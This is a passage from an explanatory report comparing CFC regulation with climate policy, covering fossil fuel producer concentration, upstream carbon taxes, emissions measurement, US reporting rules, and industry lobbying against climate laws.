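The best-known count of fossil fuel producers is the Carbon Majors database, which Richard Heede of the Climate Accountability Institute first released in 2013. According to DeSmog's *Just 36 Companies Drove Half the World’s Climate-Altering Emissions in 2023* (2025), Heede was the first to trace emissions to companies rather than countries. His 2014 paper linked 90 producers to 63 percent of the world's industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions since 1751. InfluenceMap, a British think tank, now updates the database.

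The method starts from what each company extracts. If an oil company produces a million barrels a day and burning a barrel releases 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, burning a year's output would release 146 million tonnes. If a tenth of the oil goes into asphalt and plastics that nobody burns, the company's figure falls to about 131 million. The researchers separately add emissions from the company's own flares and leaks. They need only production records and standard figures for carbon content, and don't have to know who bought the oil.

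The newest edition came out in January 2026. According to Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies*, 32 companies produced the fuel and cement behind just over half of the world's fossil carbon dioxide in 2024. It took 36 companies to reach half in 2023 and 38 five years earlier. Saudi Aramco was the largest at 1.79 billion tonnes, a little under 5 percent of the world total (Macao News, 2026).

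Fossil fuel extraction is much less concentrated than CFC production was. DuPont's share of world CFC output was at least four times Aramco's share of fossil carbon dioxide. Published shares imply that the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for fossil carbon is probably below 200, compared with about 2,600 for the American CFC-11 market. An agreement with the 32 largest producers would leave out nearly half of fossil carbon dioxide, and the remaining companies could expand to take the signatories' customers.

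An earlier edition of the database, with data for 2016 to 2022, gave the more striking figure in Smithsonian magazine's *80 Percent of Global CO2 Emissions Come From Just 57 Companies*. But the database has included whole countries as well as companies, as InfluenceMap's *The Carbon Majors Database* explains. A country's coal industry could therefore count as one producer, however many mining firms it contained, which makes the industry look more concentrated than it is.

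Governments own much of the industry. The ten largest emitters in the 2024 data were all fully or majority state-owned and together accounted for more than a quarter of fossil carbon dioxide, according to Carbon Pulse's *32 companies linked to over half of global fossil fuel and cement* (2026). Earth.org's *32 fossil fuel companies responsible for half of global CO2 emissions* puts the share of all state-controlled companies at 57 percent. Since the Industrial Revolution, state-owned companies have accounted for a smaller share, 31 percent of fossil carbon dioxide, and investor-owned ones for 24 percent, according to Eco-Business' *Asian state-owned companies dominate global carbon emissions*.

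The number of companies is a less useful guide to how hard they are to regulate when governments own them. The American government could limit DuPont's output by law and fine it for exceeding the limit. A government that owns an oil company would reduce its own income by limiting the company's output, and a foreign court can't easily force it to do so. France faced a milder form of this conflict because it owned a stake in Atochem's parent company.

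The usual objection to Carbon Majors is that oil companies burn only a little of the oil they sell. Drivers, airlines and power companies burn the rest for their own reasons. Emmett Connaire, who co-wrote the 2025 edition, rejected the industry's argument that it isn't responsible because economies need fossil fuels to grow. He told DeSmog that the companies were among the most obstructive opponents of climate policy.

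Connaire's answer is about the companies' political conduct, not about who caused a given tonne of emissions. A coal company and the operators of a power station and an aluminium smelter can each plausibly accept or deny responsibility for the same tonne. The database assigns it to the coal company by convention. It can't be used to work out how much emissions would fall if that company closed, because other mines would replace some of its coal.

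The objection matters much less for deciding where to regulate. Governments limited CFC production for practical reasons, although users released nearly all of the gas. The case for regulating carbon at the mine or refinery is equally practical and doesn't depend on who is to blame.

### A carbon tax on fewer than 3,000 businesses

Metcalf and Weisbach proposed a US tax on greenhouse gases and asked where the government should collect it.

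Their argument depends on two facts. First, a given quantity of fuel releases the same amount of carbon dioxide wherever someone burns it, so the government can tax the fuel without measuring the exhaust. Second, the business that pays the tax does not necessarily bear its cost, because it can pass the tax on in its prices. Burning a gallon of gasoline releases about 8.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so a tax of $25 a tonne adds about 22 cents a gallon. The driver faces much the same price whether the refinery or the filling station pays the tax.

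The government can therefore choose whichever layer has the fewest businesses:

- Coal: 1,438 mines
- Oil: 146 refineries
- Natural gas: 530 processing plants, or the 500 largest operators
- Gas imports: 55 border points

These add up to about 2,170. Some natural gas goes into pipelines without processing, and importers of gasoline would also have to pay, so the proposed tax allowed for up to 3,000 collection points. Carbon dioxide from burning fossil fuels made up 80 percent of American greenhouse gas emissions in 2006, and the tax would have covered nearly all of it.

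The authors thought the tax could reach close to 90 percent at modest extra cost by adding landfills, cement and steel plants, coal-mine methane and a few other sources. *Pro Growth Carbon Tax* (2019), a paper from the Alliance for Market Solutions, which campaigns for the tax, gives similar figures of about 2,300 sources for 80 percent and 6,000 for nearly 90 percent. On those figures, the first 2,300 sources add 35 percentage points of coverage per thousand sources, and the next 3,700 add less than 3.

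The tax has complications even for fossil fuels. It would overcharge for oil that becomes asphalt, so the government would need to give credits for carbon that stays in products. In 2006, that was 63 percent of the carbon in fuels used as materials. An international aviation treaty bars taxes on fuel in aircraft arriving from abroad, and ships can refuel in countries without a tax. Imported goods are the hardest problem, because a customs officer can read the price of a steel beam from an invoice but can't see how much coal went into making it. Metcalf and Weisbach suggested taxing imports at an average rate and letting a manufacturer pay less if it could prove lower emissions.

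When they wrote, no carbon price applied this far up the supply chain. The European Union, for example, applied its limit to power stations and factories. They suspected that governments had wanted to spare motorists, who already paid fuel taxes, and that free permits had helped to buy off companies that might have blocked the scheme. In 2015, California began requiring fuel suppliers to hold permits for the gasoline they sell. In 2023, the European Union adopted a second system that covers companies supplying fuel for road vehicles and buildings, though it had not begun to charge them by late 2026. Collecting a carbon price from suppliers is workable, but few governments have chosen to do it, which suggests that the number of collection points was not what held them back.

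### Cattle, soil and forests

The 80 percent figure also applies only to countries with economies like that of the United States. Worldwide, carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry is 64 percent of emissions, so the same tax applied everywhere would cover less than two-thirds of the total. In countries where farming and deforestation cause most of the emissions, it would cover much less.

Some sources of methane are practical to regulate. The five largest American sources in 2006 were the digestion of cattle and other grazing animals (126 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent), landfills (126 million), natural gas systems (102 million), coal mines (59 million) and manure (41 million). Landfills are large fixed sites, and EPA estimated that a price of $45 a tonne would eliminate more than 80 percent of their emissions. Underground mines already pump methane out for safety, so their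 operators can measure it.

No one can measure a cow's emissions outside a laboratory. The official inventory estimates cattle emissions by grouping the national herd by region, age and type and applying a typical figure to each group. Metcalf and Weisbach therefore proposed a tax per animal. The United States had about 97 million cattle in 2006, each emitting some 1.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, so a tax of $25 a tonne would have been about $30 a head. A flat tax gives farmers a reason to keep fewer cattle but not to feed them differently, so Metcalf and Weisbach would lower it for farmers who could prove they used an approved diet. EPA estimated that American farmers could cut these emissions by about 6 percent at no cost and 21 percent at $45 a tonne.

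Nitrous oxide from farmland is even harder to regulate. It made up almost 4 percent of American greenhouse gas emissions, and the amount from any field depends on soil texture, drainage, ploughing and crop residues. A tax could be collected from fertilizer manufacturers instead of farmers, but artificial fertilizer caused only about 20 percent of nitrous oxide emissions. The tax would also encourage farmers to spread more manure, which releases nitrous oxide too.

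Whether a forest counts as a source of emissions depends on the baseline. Suppose a forest absorbs 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year but would absorb 150 if nobody had disturbed it. Its owner could claim a credit for 100 tonnes if the baseline is zero, or owe tax on 50 if the baseline is the undisturbed forest. If the government announces that the baseline will be the first year of the tax, an owner can fell the trees beforehand and then earn credits as young ones grow. Metcalf and Weisbach preferred to leave forests out of the tax and let large landowners join voluntarily. That might work for American paper companies, but it does little where smallholders are clearing the forest.

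### How governments measure emissions

Most figures for carbon dioxide emissions come from fuel accounting, in which a government multiplies the amount of fuel its economy burns by the fuel's carbon content. For the same amount of heat, coal releases 93 to 104 kilograms of carbon dioxide, oil about 74 and gas about 54. The calculation covers every car and boiler without inspecting any of them. The calculation's accuracy depends on the energy statistics. In countries with good records the error is generally a few percent, but in 2015 China revised its coal use in some earlier years upward by as much as 17 percent.

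Facility reporting is more detailed but covers fewer sources. The European Union's original emissions trading system includes thousands of power stations, factories and airlines, which together cause roughly 40 percent of the EU's emissions. Each operator calculates its emissions, usually from the fuel and materials it uses. An accredited verifier must then check the report, whereas the CFC producers' figures had no such check. The operator must hand over a permit for every tonne, so it could avoid payment by under-reporting. The penalty for each missing permit is at least €100.

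Fuel accounting measures leaks poorly because leaked gas is never sold. Field measurements published in 2018 indicated that the American oil and gas industry emitted about 60 percent more methane than the official estimate, which relied on typical leak rates for each kind of equipment. Average rates tend to miss the few badly faulty sites that can release much of the total.

Satellites can now find some of those sites. The European instrument TROPOMI observes nearly the whole planet every day, but it can pick out a single source only if it emits several tonnes of methane an hour. Satellites run by the Canadian company GHGSat can detect about 100 kilograms an hour in good conditions, but only where the operator points them. Over a year, a leak of that size releases 876 tonnes of methane, which equals about 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide by the conversion factor EPA now uses. An American factory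 has to report its emissions at that level. These satellites miss smaller leaks, which are far more numerous, and anything under thick cloud. MethaneSAT, a satellite designed to measure the combined emissions of many small leaks across an oil field, stopped working in 2025 after little more than a year in orbit.

Finding a methane leak doesn't ensure that anyone fixes it. By late 2024, a United Nations service had sent governments and companies about 1,200 notices of large methane plumes and received a substantive response to around 1 percent. A year later, the response rate had risen to about 12 percent.

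Carbon dioxide is much harder to see from space. The air already contains so much of it that a large power station's plume adds only a small fraction to what a satellite measures. The method that located the illegal CFC-11 in eastern China also works less well for carbon dioxide, because plants, soils and oceans exchange more than ten times as much of it with the air as people emit, whereas CFC-11 has no natural source.

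Climate TRACE, a coalition of research groups and companies, calculates emissions from estimates of activity. For some power stations, its software detects steam from the cooling towers in satellite images, estimates how much of the time the plant is running, and multiplies by a typical emission rate. Climate TRACE has published estimates for hundreds of millions of sources, down to individual fields and stretches of road. For most of them it uses a model with local averages, because nobody has observed the source itself. The results are useful for countries that publish little data and for spotting plants whose official figures look wrong, but they would be weak evidence for fining one farmer. The software is also trained on reliable data reported by plant operators, so it can't fully replace reporting.

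### The American reporting program

The United States has had one of the most detailed reporting systems in the world, but its government has proposed to end most of it. The Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program covers 47 source categories and more than 8,000 emitters and suppliers, according to EPA (2025). A plant has to report if it emits at least 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, as J. J. Keller's *EPA extends 2025 GHG reporting deadline* (2026) explains. Suppliers of fuel and industrial gases have to report if their products would emit that much, so the program covers emissions from cars and homes without requiring their owners to report. EPA has estimated that, with suppliers included, the program covers 85 to 90 percent of national emissions. The reports can't simply be added together, because the same fuel may appear in both a supplier's figures and a power station's.

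EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program*, proposed in September 2025, would end the reporting requirement for 46 of the 47 categories. It would also end reporting by local gas distributors and suspend it until 2034 for the rest of the oil and gas industry. Congress had already overturned the rule for charging oil and gas companies for methane. In February 2026 EPA repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which also ended the duty to measure and report greenhouse gas emissions from new vehicles, according to Jones Day's *EPA Finalizes Repeal of Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*.

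EPA has not made the reporting proposal final, so the program remains law. But EPA moved the deadline for reporting 2025 emissions from March to October 2026, and then to March 10, 2027 (EPA, *GHGRP 2025 reporting deadline extended to March 10, 2027*, 2026), so no company has yet had to submit its 2025 figures. Those figures matter beyond the program because EPA used the reports to compile the national inventory (Chemnick, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*, 2026).

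Many of the companies that must report their emissions want the federal program to continue. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* describes comments from businesses that use the data to satisfy foreign governments and to show customers that their products are relatively clean. Santarsiero's *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America’s Greenhouse Gas Data* (2026) reports that oil and gas companies have tried to weaken the methane rules while keeping the federal reporting system. Eight thousand companies would find it hard to agree on a replacement for that system, so they depend on the government much more than the nineteen CFC makers, who could organize their own joint statistics.

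States could preserve part of the federal reporting system. New York adopted its own reporting rule in December 2025, partly in case the federal one disappeared, and expects the first reports in June 2027. Iowa and Missouri are challenging New York's rule in court. California copied the federal rules as of a specific date into its own, so a federal repeal would not affect California's rules. New Jersey's requirements for gas utilities refer to the federal methods without specifying a version, so a repeal could make them unusable. States also have little power over companies that do no business there, so reporting would vary by state and have gaps.

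### Who pays for control

CFCs and fossil fuels both had an enormous number of users, so the number of users does little to explain why CFCs were easier to control. The number of suppliers isn't a sufficient explanation either, at least within one country. Three thousand collection points for a fossil fuel tax are many more than the five American companies that made CFCs, but tax authorities routinely deal with far more businesses than that.

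The larger difference is the cost of control to users. A tax of $25 a tonne on the fossil carbon dioxide that Americans emitted in 2006 would have raised about $141 billion, or some $470 per person. The CFC excise tax, at its 1995 rate of $5.35 a pound, would have raised $2.8 billion, or about $12 per person, on all the CFC-11 and CFC-12 that American plants made in 1986, before any cuts. Most people never noticed what CFCs added to the price of a refrigerator. Ignoring inflation, the carbon tax would cost each person some 40 times as much as the CFC tax, and it would appear in the price of gasoline, heating and electricity.

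Tax revenue is not the same as the cost to the country, because the government can give the money back. Metcalf and Weisbach would have returned it by cutting other taxes, so that no income group lost on average. Some voters within each group could still lose. For example, someone who drives 60 miles to work can end up worse off than a neighbor with the same income who takes the train.

The sources of greenhouse gases are only partly diffuse. In the United States, a few thousand businesses supply the fuel behind most emissions, but no list of fuel suppliers can cover farming and land clearing, which matter more in much of the rest of the world. The cost of controlling emissions is spread more widely than the sources and, unlike the cost of replacing CFCs, is large enough for most households to notice. Even a tax collected from only 146 refineries would therefore lead to what Wilson called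 majoritarian politics. Fuel suppliers also have a great deal to lose, since a coal company, unlike DuPont, usually has no substitute to sell.

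## Fossil fuel companies as organized opponents

A rival explanation attributes the failure of climate policy to the small number of opponents rather than the large number of emitters. On this view, coal, oil and power companies organized as Olson would expect of firms with a great deal to lose, while the public, which stood to gain more in total, hardly organized. The argument is hard to test, because companies lobby most when a law is likely to pass and because many other people opposed the same laws. Much of the evidence comes from three American campaigns.

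### The Global Climate Coalition

In June 1989 the National Association of Manufacturers, an American business federation, set up the Global Climate Coalition with 16 member organizations. Membership peaked at 79 in 1991, then varied between 45 and 70. *Advocating inaction* (Brulle 2022) reconstructed the group's history from tax filings, testimony, press reports and interviews. On average, oil and gas organizations made up only 15 percent of the members, while electric utilities made up about 22 percent, as did the coal, steel and rail industries combined. But the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, belonged from the start and represented all the major oil companies.

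According to research Brulle cites, the Coalition's founders wanted to prevent limits on carbon similar to those chemical companies had just been forced to accept under the Montreal Protocol. The Coalition's first witness before Congress, in July 1989, worked for DuPont, which had promised 16 months earlier to stop making CFCs. DuPont also owned the oil company Conoco at the time.

Companies could oppose climate policy cheaply through the Global Climate Coalition. Dues in 1994 ranged from $2,500 to $10,000 a company, and the group's recorded spending through 2001 totaled $8.3 million. Its witnesses argued that the science was uncertain, that cutting emissions would damage the economy, and that developing countries had to cut theirs too. The Coalition celebrated the lack of binding cuts in the 1992 climate convention and claimed credit for President Clinton's 1993 decision to rely on voluntary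 measures.

The Global Climate Coalition was less successful from 1995, when governments meeting in Berlin agreed to negotiate numerical limits on greenhouse gas emissions. That December, the Coalition's own scientists told it in an internal draft that nearly all the arguments of climate skeptics were false. The Coalition still joined a public attack on Ben Santer, lead author of the IPCC chapter that found a human influence on the climate. Governments endorsed the IPCC's report anyway, and BP left the Coalition in October 1996.

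The Coalition then focused more on cost and fairness. It worked with Senators Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel on a resolution against any treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. The Senate passed it 95 to 0 in July 1997. Two months later, the Coalition and several trade associations launched a $13 million advertising campaign, which cost more than all the Coalition's other known spending combined. American negotiators accepted the Kyoto Protocol in December, but Clinton never sent it to the Senate.

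After Kyoto, the Coalition failed to raise money for another campaign because most members thought the Senate would block the treaty without their help. Most of the big oil and car companies left over the next few years, under pressure from shareholders and environmental campaigners. After President George W. Bush rejected the treaty in 2001, official talking points for a meeting with the Coalition said he had done so "in part, based on input from you".

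That is weak evidence of influence, since officials often flatter their guests. The 95 to 0 vote suggests that opposition to a treaty like Kyoto extended far beyond the Coalition's members, although eight years of lobbying may have helped spread it. Brulle notes that the government took no successful action to limit American carbon emissions while the Coalition existed. But Congress also passed no limit in the years after the Coalition closed.

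### The energy tax of 1993

Clinton proposed a broad energy tax in February 1993, mainly to reduce the budget deficit. Erlandson (1994) records in *The Btu Tax Experience* that he also proposed it because it "combats pollution". The tax on each fuel depended on its heat content, measured in British thermal units (Btu). *Assessing the impact of a BTU tax on the US economy* gives the rates as 25.7 cents per million Btu for coal, natural gas and nuclear power and 59.9 cents for refined oil products.

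*Taxes* (1993), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, said the lower rate for coal and gas was meant to appease Byrd, who represented the coal state of West Virginia, and Clinton's chief of staff, a former gas executive. Given standard figures for carbon content, the tax would have been about $8 per tonne of carbon dioxide from oil, $5 from gas and less than $3 from coal, the dirtiest of the three.

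Each concession encouraged other industries to ask for one. Jerry Jasinowski of the National Association of Manufacturers counted more than a dozen special provisions in the bill, according to Time's *I Hear You, I Hear You*. In April his association and the American Petroleum Institute joined 1,600 large companies, small businesses and farmers to form the American Energy Alliance, solely to defeat the tax. The alliance paid a public relations firm more than $1 million. It also had about 120 lobbyists, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Energy Plan Unravels As Lobbyists Pick It Apart*, and concentrated on 10 to 15 farming and oil states. In some of them it paid for polls showing that most voters disliked the tax and sent the results to lawmakers. By June 9 the administration was conceding defeat.

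In March the Senate had voted 53 to 46 against an amendment to remove the BTU tax, but its Finance Committee later replaced the tax with one of 4.3 cents a gallon on gasoline (League of Conservation Voters' *Using Free Markets to Spur Energy Efficiency*). Treasury Secretary Lloyd Bentsen and the American Petroleum Institute gave different explanations for the defeat, and both had obvious reasons for the ones they chose. Bentsen blamed the major oil companies, while the institute said the American people had "resoundingly opposed" the tax (Oil & Gas Journal's *Clinton's BTU Tax*).

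A few groups organized the campaign, but the opposition was broad. Nearly every company buys energy, so factories and farms had the same reason as oil companies to fight a tax on all energy. Once the tax applied mainly to motor fuel, much of the opposition disappeared. Chemical Week's *Revised energy tax called less harsh* reported that industry groups were taking "no position" on the replacement. Motorists, who would pay much of it, had no comparable organization. Business was also divided over the wider budget. *Unlikely Heroes of Progressive Taxation* (2023), a history of the episode, credits business leaders with helping Clinton's tax package pass by a narrow majority.

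### The cap-and-trade bill of 2009 and 2010

The American Clean Energy and Security Act, known as Waxman-Markey after its sponsors, came closer to limiting American emissions than any bill before it. It would have cut them to 17 percent below the 2005 level by 2020 and 83 percent below by 2050, and companies would have traded a fixed number of emission permits. The House passed it in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, as Drexel University's *Fossil Fuel Industries* notes. Senate Democrats, a few votes short, gave up on it a year later.

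Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on the bill, according to Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy*, but not all of them opposed it. General Electric and the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric were among the largest spenders, and both stood to gain from it. Utilities with many gas-fired plants tended to lobby for the bill, and those with many coal-fired plants against it. Some companies belonged to one coalition that supported climate legislation and another that opposed it. They may have preferred no law but wanted to help write any that Congress was going to pass.

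The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode tried to measure how much the lobbying mattered. They needed to know what each company expected to gain or lose, but did not trust the companies to say, so they estimated this from share prices and betting prices. At the time, people could bet on whether the United States would adopt cap-and-trade, and the betting price reflected how likely bettors thought this was. If the odds rise from 40 to 50 percent and a company's shares fall by 1 percent as a result, investors must think that passage would cost the company about 10 percent of its value. *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds* (Gabbatiss, 2019) describes how the economists compared these estimates with each company's lobbying and used the results in a model of firms competing to influence a law.

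Companies expected to lose from the bill, such as Marathon Oil, Ford and Walmart, lobbied more effectively per dollar than those expected to gain, although the two sides spent similar amounts. In the model, lobbying as a whole reduced the bill's chances of passing by 13 percentage points, from 55 to 42 percent according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*. An earlier estimate put the climate damage from the bill's failure at $467 billion, so the expected damage attributable to lobbying is 13 percent of that, or about $60 billion.

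On these figures, lobbying mattered, but the bill would have had a 45 percent chance of failing without it. Meng lists other reasons for the defeat, including the death of Senator Edward Kennedy, which cost the Democrats their filibuster-proof majority, and Obama's decision to put health care first. The method requires a share price, so it can't directly measure what private companies and trade associations stood to lose. The 13 points also come from a model of how lobbying works, which could be wrong even if the share price data are right.

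### What lobbying totals can prove

*The climate lobby* (Brulle, 2018) gives the most complete count of American climate lobbying. Brulle searched about 1.9 million federal lobbying records for terms such as "global warming", "carbon" and "fuel economy" and found 64,162 relevant reports. He then estimated each industry's spending on climate lobbying from the share of its reports that mentioned climate. If a tenth of an industry's reports in a year mentioned climate and it spent $50 million on lobbying, he counted $5 million.

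Spending on climate lobbying at the US federal level totaled just over $2 billion from 2000 to 2016, or 3.9 percent of all federal lobbying spending. Electric utilities spent $554 million, fossil fuel companies $370 million and transport companies $252 million. These three sectors and the main business associations together outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about ten to one.

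That ratio does not measure spending for and against climate laws, because the keyword search does not identify which side a company took. Pacific Gas and Electric's lobbying for Waxman-Markey counts as utility spending, just like a coal utility's lobbying against it. The total also leaves out advertising, so it would not include a campaign like the one before Kyoto.

Comparing spending with results can be misleading too. Climate lobbying totaled $58 million in the Congress of 2001 to 2002, when a climate law had little chance of passing. It rose to $716 million in 2009 to 2010, when Democrats controlled Congress and the White House, and fell to $154 million by 2015 to 2016. The bill that attracted the most lobbying got the furthest, but that doesn't mean lobbying helped it. Low spending in a year without a serious bill is equally poor evidence that the industry was weak.

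Brulle did not try to estimate the effect of lobbying. He cites a study of 98 policy issues that found few consistent effects of money but a strong bias toward keeping things as they are. This bias helped opponents of climate laws, who could block a bill by winning in a single committee or chamber.

### What Exxon's scientists knew

Internal documents give better evidence of what companies knew than of what their campaigns achieved. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) examined 32 internal Exxon documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's researchers. Twelve of these contained 16 temperature projections, made between 1977 and 2003. The study counted a projection as accurate if it matched later measurements within the statistical margin of error.

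By that standard, 63 to 83 percent of the projections were accurate. The range reflects two tests, one of warming over time and one that allowed for wrong guesses about future carbon dioxide levels. On average, the company's scientists projected warming of 0.20°C per decade, about the same as government and university scientists. Exxon's public statements, however, emphasized doubt. ExxonMobil has responded that its understanding developed along with that of other scientists. That is compatible with the study's main result, but it does not explain why the company's public statements differed from its research. Two of the study's three authors had given expert advice in lawsuits against oil companies, though anyone can check their comparison of projections with temperatures.

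DuPont also had capable scientists, and in 1986 their calculations helped persuade its managers to accept a limit on CFCs. Exxon's good forecasts did not have that effect, so knowledge of the harm can't explain why the two companies behaved so differently.

### Free-riding between countries or conflict within them

Many scholars have explained weak climate policy as a problem between countries. A country pays for its own emission cuts but shares the benefit with the whole world, so each has an incentive to free-ride on the others' cuts. Keohane (2016) called these incentives "malign". In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued that the more important conflict is within countries, between those who would gain and those who would lose from climate policy. If free-riding were the main obstacle, they reasoned, countries would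 act when others did and do nothing without a treaty to stop cheating. They found that governments' policies fit neither prediction.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that standard models of free-riding do not make those predictions, so the evidence cannot count against the models. Suppose, for example, that each tonne of emissions avoided is worth $5 to the country that avoids it and $50 to the world. The country will make every cut that costs less than $5 a tonne, with or without a treaty and whatever other countries do. It is still free-riding, because it ignores the cuts that cost between $5 and $50. Both theories would therefore predict some action without a treaty.

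Aklin and Mildenberger have since looked for more direct evidence with Mark Buntaine, running three experiments on public opinion in ten major emitting countries. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, they report that a government's unconditional pledge raised support for ambitious policy in other countries, while a promise to act if others did had no such effect. This suggests that voters are not simply waiting for a fair bargain, though governments may be.

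The American campaigns suggest that the two explanations are hard to separate. The $13 million advertising campaign used the slogan "It's not global and it won't work", and the Senate demanded cuts from developing countries in its 1997 resolution. Domestic opponents of the treaty used the free-rider problem as their argument. The argument probably worked because people with no stake in coal or oil thought it was reasonable.

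### Whose assets lose value

*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2020) describes the conflict as one between two groups of asset owners. Some hold assets that cause climate change, such as oil fields, which lose value under climate policy. Others hold assets that climate change threatens, such as beachfront property, which lose value without such policy. Because wealth brings political power, a policy that shrinks the coal industry also leaves it less able to fight later policies. The conflict is fiercer when owners could lose everything rather than part of their income.

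This theory explains some behavior that free-riding doesn't. A free-rider wants everyone else to cut emissions, but Saudi Arabia has tried to undermine the IPCC's work on limiting warming to 1.5°C. That makes sense only if it wants nobody to cut. Other countries' cuts reduce demand for its oil. The theory is also consistent with companies changing sides, as some carmakers did once they hoped to profit from electric vehicles.

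The prediction about threatened owners has been much less accurate. Colgan and colleagues pointed to a 2017 letter in which investors with $22 trillion in assets urged governments to support the Paris Agreement. But van 't Klooster and Hochstenbach (2026) observe that banks and insurers still help finance fossil fuels and have recently abandoned important climate initiatives. Ski resorts have rarely become centers of climate activism, and voters in high-risk coastal states keep electing parties that deny climate change. Van 't Klooster and Hochstenbach consider the reason unclear.

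Free-riding may partly explain why businesses threatened by climate change lobby less than fossil fuel companies. Suppose a national law would close a $1 billion coal mine and prevent 1 percent of the future damage from climate change. The mine's owner has $1 billion at stake in the law. The owner of a $1 billion beach hotel that climate change would otherwise destroy has about $10 million at stake, because the other 99 percent of the damage depends on what happens elsewhere. Insurers may also lose less from climate change than expected, because they can raise premiums or leave an area.

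### Voters and state-owned producers

Both theories about domestic conflict can attribute too much of ordinary voters' resistance to companies. In a 2016 referendum in Washington State, 59 percent of voters rejected a carbon tax, although oil companies largely stayed out of the campaign. In a second referendum in 2018, oil companies spent about $30 million against a carbon fee, with BP spending the most, and 57 percent rejected it. The 2016 vote shows that a carbon tax can lose badly without much industry opposition. The two results do not prove that the 2018 spending had no effect, because the proposals differed and environmental groups were divided over the first one.

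Concentrated opponents do not always have the advantage over dispersed ones. The French government abandoned a planned increase in fuel taxes in December 2018 after weeks of "yellow vest" protests, which began among motorists rather than oil companies. In 2025 Canada stopped charging consumers for the carbon in their fuel but kept its carbon price for large industrial emitters.

Some voters also depend on the industry. Colgan and colleagues describe the Polish city of Bełchatów, where one coal and power company directly employs 8,000 people and the rest of the city's 60,000 residents depend on it indirectly. These residents have reason to see climate policy as a threat even without industry advertising.

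Lobbying explains even less in countries whose governments own the producers. The Saudi government depends on income from Saudi Aramco, the largest company in the Carbon Majors data, so the company does not have to win over a reluctant government. American lobbying may have weakened the Kyoto Protocol by keeping the United States out, but it can't explain why state-owned companies in Saudi Arabia or China kept expanding.

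### Why fuel companies had fewer options than CFC makers

CFCs were a tiny part of Hoechst's business, and DuPont hoped to sell its customers a more expensive substitute. An oil company's reserves, drilling equipment and refineries have little value unless people keep burning oil. The company can buy wind farms, but its skill at finding oil gives it little advantage over other buyers, and wind farms don't make its oil fields worth more. A limit on fossil fuels is therefore a much greater threat to an oil company than a limit on CFCs was to DuPont.

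The American campaigns suggest that companies' positions on regulation depended more on what else they could sell than on how many competitors they had. Within the power industry, utilities with many gas plants supported the Waxman-Markey climate bill, while those dependent on coal fought it. DuPont accepted limits on CFCs, but one of its officials testified for the Global Climate Coalition, which opposed mandatory cuts in greenhouse gas emissions.

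Compensation could in principle reduce fuel companies' opposition to regulation, as substitutes for CFCs reduced DuPont's. Meng and Rode calculated that the Waxman-Markey bill would have been more likely to pass if it had given more free permits to the companies most opposed to it. This would have meant giving large polluters permits that the government could otherwise have sold, which Meng and Rode acknowledged might be unpopular.

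### Federal policy and company positions since 2025

American policy has recently favored the opponents of climate regulation. The United States left the Paris Agreement for a second time in January 2026, a few weeks before EPA repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. In 2022 Congress had chosen large tax credits for clean energy instead of a carbon price, and much of the resulting factory investment went to Republican districts. In 2025 a Republican Congress still ended the credits for buying electric cars and cut short those for wind and solar power, although by Colgan and colleagues' reasoning the new factories' owners and workers should have defended the credits. Congress kept most of the support for nuclear power and grid batteries.

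BP, the first big oil company to leave the Global Climate Coalition, announced in February 2025 that it would raise its spending on oil and gas to about $10 billion a year and cut its planned investment in low-carbon energy by more than $5 billion a year. Its investors had complained that returns were too low. DuPont was also disappointed by the profits from its CFC substitutes, but by then it could no longer legally go back to CFCs.

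## Climate deals among the largest emitting states

Billions of people cause greenhouse gas emissions, but most emissions come from a few countries. A deal among those countries' governments might therefore cover most emissions, and several groups of large emitters have tried to make one.

### How concentrated emissions are by country

World emissions in 2025, leaving out land clearing, were 54.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, according to EDGAR's *GHG emissions of all world countries* (2026), a report from the European Commission's emissions database. Argus Media's *Global GHG emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (2026) gives the largest shares, and Schulz and Bozesan (2026), in *The 2025 emissions data*, list totals for smaller emitters. Together they give these sums:

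| Largest emitters | European Union counted as one | European Union counted as 27 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Top three | 49 percent | 49 percent |
| Top five | 60 percent | 56 percent |
| Top ten | 70 percent | 66 percent |

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for emissions by country is about 1,150 if the European Union counts as one emitter. Emissions are far more concentrated by country than by fossil fuel company, for which the index is probably below 200, but less than half as concentrated as the American CFC-11 market was.

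The number of states that matter for climate is similar to the number that mattered for ozone. In 1986, 24 industrial countries made about 85 percent of the world's CFCs. Members of the G20, a forum of large economies, other than the African Union cause 76 percent of greenhouse gas emissions, according to the UN summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). These members form only 17 parties because the European Union negotiates as a bloc.

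The table compares the five largest current emitters, whose ranking depends on the measure. The middle column counts only carbon dioxide, including emissions from land clearing, and is based on *World's biggest historic polluter* (Evans, 2026).

| Emitter | Share of 2025 emissions | Share of carbon dioxide since 1850 | Tonnes per person, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 29.5 percent | 13 percent | 11.1 |
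| United States | 11.1 percent | 20 percent | 17.5 |
| India | 8.3 percent | about 3 percent | 3.1 |
| European Union | 5.8 percent | 12 percent | 7.1 |
| Russia | 4.8 percent | 7 percent | 18.1 |

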